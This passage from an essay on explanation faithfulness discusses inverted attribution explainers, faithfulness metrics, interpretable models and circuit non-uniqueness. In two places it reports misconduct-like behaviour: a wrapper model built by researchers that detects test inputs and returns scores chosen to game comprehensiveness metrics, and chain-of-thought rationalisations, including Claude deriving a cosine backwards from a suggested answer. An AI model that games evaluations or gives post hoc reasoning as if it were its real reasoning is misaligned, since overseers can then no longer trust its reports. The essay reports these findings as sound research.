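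Patel's results show a similar effect in practice. He rounded each person's age into bins before passing it to the forest, then compared the change in the age score with the change in the predicted probability. The correlation was between 0.42 and 0.76 for SHAP but only about 0.10 for LIME. One explanation he offers is completeness, which requires any change in the output to appear somewhere in the SHAP scores. LIME's surrogate can absorb such a change in its constant term.

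One possible check for inversion is whether a reader can recover the output from the explanation without the feature values. A history score of +1 always means approval and −1 always means refusal. But exact occlusion's income score also reveals every decision, and anyone who knows the base value can recover the output by adding up SHAP scores. The check can also miss an inverted explainer. For example, one might name history, without a sign, whenever the applicant's history agrees with the decision, and otherwise name nothing. A reader who sees "history" cannot tell an approval from a refusal without knowing whether the history was good.

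The strongest sign of inversion is three results together: changing the cited feature does not have the claimed effect, the feature's score still follows the output when another feature changes the output, and calculating the score exactly instead of estimating it makes no difference. These checks miss an inverted explainer that happens to credit income, which only a test on a different model can expose.

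Reproduce-by-Poking, Tan and colleagues' proposed repair, checks for almost the opposite pattern. It perturbs a feature without changing the prediction, and lowers the feature's score if that score changes. An explainer that uses only the decision gives the same score after the perturbation, so the deviation is 0 and the repair leaves the inverted score at +1. The earlier calculation assumed a deviation of 1 and therefore overstated the repair's effect.

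### The errors and cases compared

The table applies the checks to the ordinary errors and the main cases. Some entries are inferences from the published results, because few of the experimenters ran these exact checks.

| Explanation | Error survives exact calculation? | Cited feature has the claimed effect? | Score follows output with feature fixed? | Output readable from explanation? | Verdict |
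|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact occlusion, loan model | No error | Yes | No | Yes | Correct |
| Exact occlusion, $x_1x_2$ | No error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Sampling noise | No | On average | Only by chance | Depends on method | Ordinary error |
| Badly fitting surrogate | Yes | Roughly | Not usually | Not usually | Ordinary error |
| Unfamiliar probe inputs | Yes | For those inputs | Not usually | Depends on method | Ordinary error |
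| Expected-output SHAP, loan model | Yes | No | No | Yes | Ordinary error if the question is about the model |
| Inverted loan explainer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Inversion |
| L2X's one-pixel code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Inversion |
| Selector that hides $x_{11}$ | Yes | Yes | Follows the branch | Partly | Ordinary unfaithfulness |
| Top features for the predicted class | Yes | Yes | When the class flips | Often | Partly inverted |
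| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Ordinary unfaithfulness |
| Complete score for a single feature | Yes | For the full change from the baseline | No other feature to change | Yes | Partly inverted |
| Citations added to RAG answers | Does not apply | Often not | Not tested | Not usually | Partly inverted |
| Claude's cosine of 0.8 | Does not apply | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Inversion |
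| Planted features (2025) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Undetermined |

In the partly inverted cases, different parts of the explanation depend on the output. In a top-features list, the choice of evidence depends on the output, but the scores don't. A complete score for a single feature depends wholly on two outputs, though it accurately describes the change between them. In RAG citations, the choice of some documents depends on the output, but the experiments don't show how many.

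### Tests that reward inversion

A common test of an explanation is whether someone can predict the output from it. The inverted loan explainer scores perfectly because it computed its explanation from the output. The test measures how much information about the output the explanation contains, but not how that information got there.

In an extreme case, Hsia and colleagues built explanations for film reviews from predicted labels alone. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in training reviews with the predicted label than in the others, then selected the highest-scoring words in the review. With 100 tokens, EVAL-X predicted the correct label from these words 92.4% of the time, almost the same as the model's own accuracy of 92.5%.

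Tests that remove words have a different weakness. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the selected words are deleted, and sufficiency measures how well those words alone preserve it. Hsia and colleagues wrapped the original model in a second one that detected whether an input was a whole review or a fragment made for testing. The wrapper passed whole reviews to the original model, so their predictions and explanations stayed the same. For fragments, it returned whatever confidence would give the best score. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words chosen at random. This shows that a better score need not mean a better explanation, but it is not an example of inversion.

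A faithfulness score for chains of thought can rate rationalisations above faithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared one such score with human judgments of faithfulness. The score ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one only 34.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among correct answers, faithful reasoning scored 0.230 on average, while reasoning that annotators judged post hoc scored 0.405. The paper suggests that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when the tester removes some of its steps, so the steps appear not to matter, while a rationalisation closely tied to its answer appears to matter more.

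### How well faithfulness metrics detect known errors

To test a faithfulness metric, researchers need pairs of explanations where they already know which is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful explanation higher. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), that study found sufficiency and comprehensiveness more diagnostic than other metrics, but it used random explanations as the unfaithful ones. Random explanations do not depend on the output, so a metric that rates them low may still rate an inverted explanation high.

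In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a harder comparison that is closer to a test for inversion. They edited a language model's knowledge in two ways that led to the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer, so both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "She is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, although the output is the same.

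They tested seven metrics on verbal explanations instead of feature scores, across four tasks and two models. No metric was significantly better than guessing in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable one rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. It scored between 0.509 and 0.609, and was significantly above 0.5, the score for guessing, in five of the eight. Another metric, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. On chains of thought from an analogy task, it scored 0.318 for one model and 0.939 for the other.

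Some of the very low scores reflect how Zaman and Srivastava counted ties. One yes-or-no metric scored 0.000 in every combination, probably because it gave both explanations the same grade and a tie counted as a failure. The edits were also less reliable on the analogy task, so the supposedly faithful explanation may not always have been faithful. Still, metrics that give a range of scores rarely produce ties, and they often did no better than chance.

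Metrics also conflict with each other, even when nobody tries to manipulate them. Sarpong and Commey report that a method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. Akter et al. (2026) warn in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that results also depend on the baseline and on the order in which the tester removes features.

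Such a disagreement can arise without any mistake. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.6 to an applicant's score for high income, high savings or both, and 0.4 for a verified address. An applicant with high income, high savings and a verified address gets a score of 1.

| Selected feature | Score with only this feature | Loss in sufficiency | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
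| Income | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Address | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Income ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score, but the address ranks higher on comprehensiveness because savings can replace income and nothing can replace the address.

### Whether inversion needs its own name

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such metrics share one incompletely specified requirement. To apply it, an evaluator must decide what an explanation implies about the model, which inputs to compare, and how to combine the results. On this view, a separate concept of inversion may be unnecessary. The inverted history score implies that history affected the decision, but changing the history shows that it did not. The score is therefore unfaithful, however the explainer produced it.

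The legal setting they study supports this argument. US lenders who refuse a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that those reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. A notice that wrongly cites credit history fails this requirement, and the applicant will waste the same two years repairing her credit, whether the error came from random sampling or from working backwards from the output.

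The 2025 experiments also partly support the skeptic. For the random forest explained with SHAP, planting a feature raised reliance on the output only from 8.7% to 11.4%, but lowered faithfulness from 67.3% to 47.3%. If reliance had not changed, the inversion score would still have risen to 37.8%, almost the reported 38.2%. For SHAP on a small text model, however, reliance rose from 7.4% to 46.0% and accounted for most of the increase in the inversion score. Both results are hard to interpret because of the problems with how the paper defines reliance.

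The best reason for a separate name is that an inverted explainer can give correct scores, as this one does for income at the first bank. If that bank replaces its model with one that uses only credit history, every notice based on the explainer will be wrong. Shanklin and colleagues' framework cannot distinguish this explainer from occlusion because it is limited to tests that compare inputs to a fixed model. An explainer can be inverted without being unfaithful, since "inverted" describes how it produced its scores and "unfaithful" describes the scores themselves.

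Distinguishing inversion from other errors also helps in choosing a remedy. More samples reduce noise, a more flexible surrogate can fit better, and a different definition of an absent feature can make SHAP describe the model instead of the data. None of these would help an explainer that uses only the decision, because it needs evidence about what the model does on other inputs. But for someone who only wants to know whether a particular score is right, calling the explainer inverted adds little to calling the score unfaithful.

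## Whether an attribution should describe the function or the computation

A courier charges for the larger of two numbers, one based on a parcel's size ($x_1$) and the other on its weight ($x_2$). One program compares the numbers and returns the larger. A second program makes no comparison and computes

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2 + |x_1 - x_2|}{2}$$

For a parcel with a size of 3 and a weight of 1, the second program gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the same as the first. The programs agree for every pair of numbers, so they compute the same function.

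The two programs use the weight differently, however. The first uses it only to decide which number to return. The second adds it to the sum and then subtracts it inside the difference, so it cancels out. An attribution method cannot reflect how each program uses the weight if its scores depend only on how the output varies with the inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), both programs get scores of (2, 0) from occlusion, (2.5, 0.5) from baseline SHAP and (3, 0) from Integrated Gradients.

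Under the working definition, an inverted explanation would be much the same if the model had reached its output in another way. The two banks in the loan example used different functions, so that example doesn't settle whether a different program for the same function counts as "another way". If it does, occlusion, SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet that half of the definition but not the other half, because they also use the model's behaviour on other inputs.

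### Explaining the function

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get identical attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that attribution is defined as assigning credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition does not refer to the network's internal workings. Training can also reach either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and they think the explanation should not depend on which one it reaches.

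LRP-α1β0, the backward rule that counts only positive contributions, violates this requirement. A network can compute the second program's formula with ReLUs, because $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$. For the parcel at (3, 1), the output then receives 1.5 directly from the size, 0.5 directly from the weight, and 1 from a ReLU whose only positive input is the size, so the rule gives scores of (2.5, 0.5). Another network could compute $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which also equals the larger of the two inputs, and the rule would then give the same parcel scores of (2, 1).

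The last network starts with the weight and adds the excess, so someone interested in the computation might defend this difference. But nobody could work out those steps from the scores (2, 1), because one number per input is too little to describe a sequence of steps, even when the scores depend on them.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, also treat attribution as a description of a function. They show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model $g$ to the original model $f$ near an input $x_0$:

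$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\bigl[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\bigr]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ determines which changes are likely, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two models. The methods differ only in their choice of $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. For example, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion compare outputs, whereas Integrated Gradients compares slopes. Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the framework.

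The framework helps explain why the methods disagree. The explanation "the charge equals the size" is exactly right for parcels near (3, 1), but for a parcel at (0, 4) it predicts a charge of 0 when the true charge is 4. If both numbers range from 0 to 4, every linear explanation is wrong by at least 1 somewhere. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that no explanation is best until the user says which inputs it should cover.

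One proposal is to choose attribution methods by model recovery: if the original model is itself simple, the method should be able to return that model. This is a sensible check on whether a method describes the function, but it cannot show whether the method describes the computation, because a network can compute even a simple sum in a roundabout way.

### Models that agree on the data

The courier's two programs may not compute the same function on a real computer. Suppose both store numbers in eight bits, so a total above 255 starts again from 0. For a parcel at (200, 100), the first program returns 200. The second adds the numbers to get 300, which it stores as 44. It then adds the difference of 100 and halves the result, returning 72.

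If the courier has only ever carried parcels with both numbers below 128, its records can't distinguish the programs. Neither can the attributions for a small parcel with a baseline of (0, 0). But an engineer who reads the second program will see the addition and can predict the fault before a large parcel arrives. This is a good reason to explain the computation even when the explanation will only be used to predict outputs.

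Trained models can also agree on all the available data and differ elsewhere. In the week when every high earner used a blue application form, a model that approved blue forms would have made the same decisions as the one that used income. Implementation invariance doesn't require the two models to get the same attributions, because they would disagree about a high earner with a white form. Occlusion gives all the credit to income for one model and to colour for the other. Expected-output SHAP, calculated from that week's applicants, splits the credit equally between income and colour for both models. So anyone who says an attribution should describe "the function" also has to say whether that includes the function's outputs on inputs that never occur in the data.

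*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) takes the stricter view that the explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing tangible about a complex decision function unless the reader can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The impossibility theorems support a similar warning for complete and linear methods. The paper's claim seems too strong for occlusion with a stated baseline, which reveals the difference between two outputs. It is more convincing about other inputs, since one explanation gives no reason to expect the same behaviour on them.

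### Interpretable models in place of explanations

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. If a separate explanation matched a model everywhere, the original model would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, without anyone knowing which person.

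Close agreement isn't enough for Rudin either, because an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess someone's risk of being arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not. She would call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

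The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to those that stand in for the whole model. Each occlusion score is the difference between two of the model's own outputs, so it can be exact without replacing the model. The argument that an explanation may use different features from the model applies more widely. The inverted loan explainer matches 95% of the decisions but relies on a feature that the model ignores. ProPublica's model has the same fault if Rudin is right about COMPAS.

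Rudin's alternative depends on whether a good interpretable model exists. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She has also proposed that anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should first have to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) observes that this rule would probably rule out black boxes for nearly all such decisions. But *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, accepts that nobody knows how to build interpretable equivalents of many modern models, including large language models.

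Another option is to make the explanation part of the model, as Al-Shedivat and colleagues did. Their network, which predicts through small linear models, misclassified 0.73% of handwritten digits, compared with 0.75% for an ordinary network, so this design doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

However, it does not show the whole computation. When the network predicted poverty in Uganda from satellite images and household surveys, it tended to choose one of two linear models, one mostly for urban areas and the other mostly for rural ones. The chosen model shows how the network weighed the survey answers, but not how it used the satellite image to choose that model. This omission is much like leaving out the feature that decides which branch applies.

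### Tracing the steps inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to recover the steps themselves, so they require an explanation to state what algorithm a network runs and where in the network it runs. For example, some units of an image network might detect edges, others might combine the edges into right angles, and a last unit might check that there are four right angles. The part of the network that does this is called a circuit. Such an explanation could in principle distinguish the courier's two programs.

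Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's tests lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network on XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For every possible circuit in the network, they deleted everything else and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. Of these, 85 did so perfectly. For each one, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its units as logic gates.

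Some of the 85 circuits may contain others, so there could be fewer real rivals. But a second test had the same problem. The researchers started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network whose internal states responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 matches in total. The two algorithms are like the courier's programs, except that both seemed to be running in the same network.

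The number of circuit interpretations increased with network size, from a median of 38 for the smallest networks to 910,000 for the largest, which had only five units in each hidden layer. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to about four. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently but say that this would need to be shown.

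*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from a larger model, GPT-2, for its conclusion that several distinct mechanisms can each support the same task. It searched for separate circuits that could work out who receives something in a sentence, penalising overlap with circuits already found. Two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, had only 96 connections in common, and each scored 100% with the rest of the network switched off.

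Whether GPT-2 normally uses both circuits is less clear. Removing only the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46.2%, although more than 92% of the second remained. The 96 connections they share may be important, or the rest of the network may interfere with the second circuit. The paper describes the overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of connections of the same sizes would share only about 46. A circuit that can do a task alone may also work differently from the whole network.

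Different circuits can describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but those found with common words also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in the circuits for most frequency groups retained at least 99% of the performance. The test could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

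Analysing a network that has learned nothing can also produce plausible findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond, because their analysis had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper trained probes on the internal signals of BERT, a language model, to detect whether film reviews were favourable. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but the paper's test could not distinguish trained BERT at any layer from 100 copies with random weights.

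A probe can succeed on a random network because the words in a review indicate the writer's opinion, and random layers preserve some of that information. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network computed anything about opinions. The same comparison did support a finding about a different model, in which probes on the final layers predicted the locations of places significantly better than probes on random layers.

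These results count against claims to have found the only circuit for a task, but narrower claims can still hold. For example, the evidence that Claude used a suggested answer to work out a cosine comes from changing the suggestion and suppressing particular signals, so it does not require a unique map of everything else the model did.

### Networks with a known mechanism

The best way to check a claim about a computation is to use a system whose computation is already known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either $A$ or $B$ alone does not change the output, so three explanations pass the usual circuit test. Forcing one unit to 1 while the input stays at 0 distinguishes them.

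| Explanation | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Output when $X = 0$ and $A$ is forced to 1 | Output when $X = 0$ and $B$ is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $A$ matters | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Only $B$ matters | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The real system | | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the simplest explanation would give the wrong answer here, because that explanation leaves out one of the two units. The extra interventions identify the right explanation, but only because the designer knew which units to change. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

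Bayat Makou and colleagues used trained networks for a similar check. They gave small language models two rules and a cue indicating which one to follow. One rule required the model to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. The researchers first switched off components in six models and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Their method for comparing circuits then detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they found one copying mechanism for common and rare words merely because their method cannot detect two.

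However, the two rules also differ in their input-output behaviour. Changing the relevant word in the prompt should change a copied answer but not a memorised one, so occlusion could distinguish them too. A harder test would use two networks that compute exactly the same function by different known steps, like the courier's programs. Occlusion would have to fail that test, and a method that traces the computation should pass it.

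Chen and colleagues object to benchmarks that score a circuit by how closely it matches a mechanism chosen in advance, because such scoring assumes that only one explanation is right. That assumption is more reasonable when an engineer built the mechanism than when it emerged in training. But even an engineer may have built two routes to the same output, as in the table above.

### Reasons that a person can contest

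Another view is that a person affected by a decision needs a justification she can challenge, whether or not it describes what caused the decision. Courts work partly in this way. A losing party can appeal against a judge's written reasons, regardless of what first inclined the judge towards the other side. On this view, a rationalisation is acceptable if its reasons are good and somebody will stand by them.

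The courier's customer does not need to know which program calculated the charge. "We charge by size because it is the larger number" is a reason she can check with a tape measure and a scale. If she shows that the true size is 2, either program will lower the charge.

The inverted loan explanation fails this test. A refused applicant may prove that the bad credit history belongs to somebody else, but the model will still refuse her. A reason is contestable only if refuting it can change the decision, either because the model depends on it or because a person at the bank will overrule the model. In the first case, the justification has to be right about the function, though not about the internal steps. In the second, it doesn't have to describe the model at all, but the bank has to follow through and overrule the model when the reason is refuted. US lenders don't have this second option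 if Shanklin and colleagues are right that the reasons lenders give must accurately reflect the model's decision.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not be useful. *Position* gives the example of an explanation that correctly names the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but the change is to the person's age, which they can't alter. It says faithfulness is usually necessary, but that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an output may not need it.

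### What a faithful explanation says about the world

Scientists often want to learn about the world from a model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify a claim about how a phenomenon works. The model and explanation can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from outside the model.

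Suppose a model accurately predicts a disease from a genetic marker that usually accompanies the gene responsible. A faithful attribution credits the marker, and tracing the model's internal steps would also lead to it. Both descriptions of the model are correct, but a drug aimed at the marker would do nothing. To find that out, a biologist has to study patients who have the marker or the gene but not both.

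Researchers often don't say which kind of explanation they want. *Position* reports that only 11% of 617 recent papers on explainability formally defined their objective. This figure is approximate because a language model did the counting, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. When the objective isn't stated, two researchers can disagree about whether an attribution is faithful because one is asking about the function and the other about the computation.
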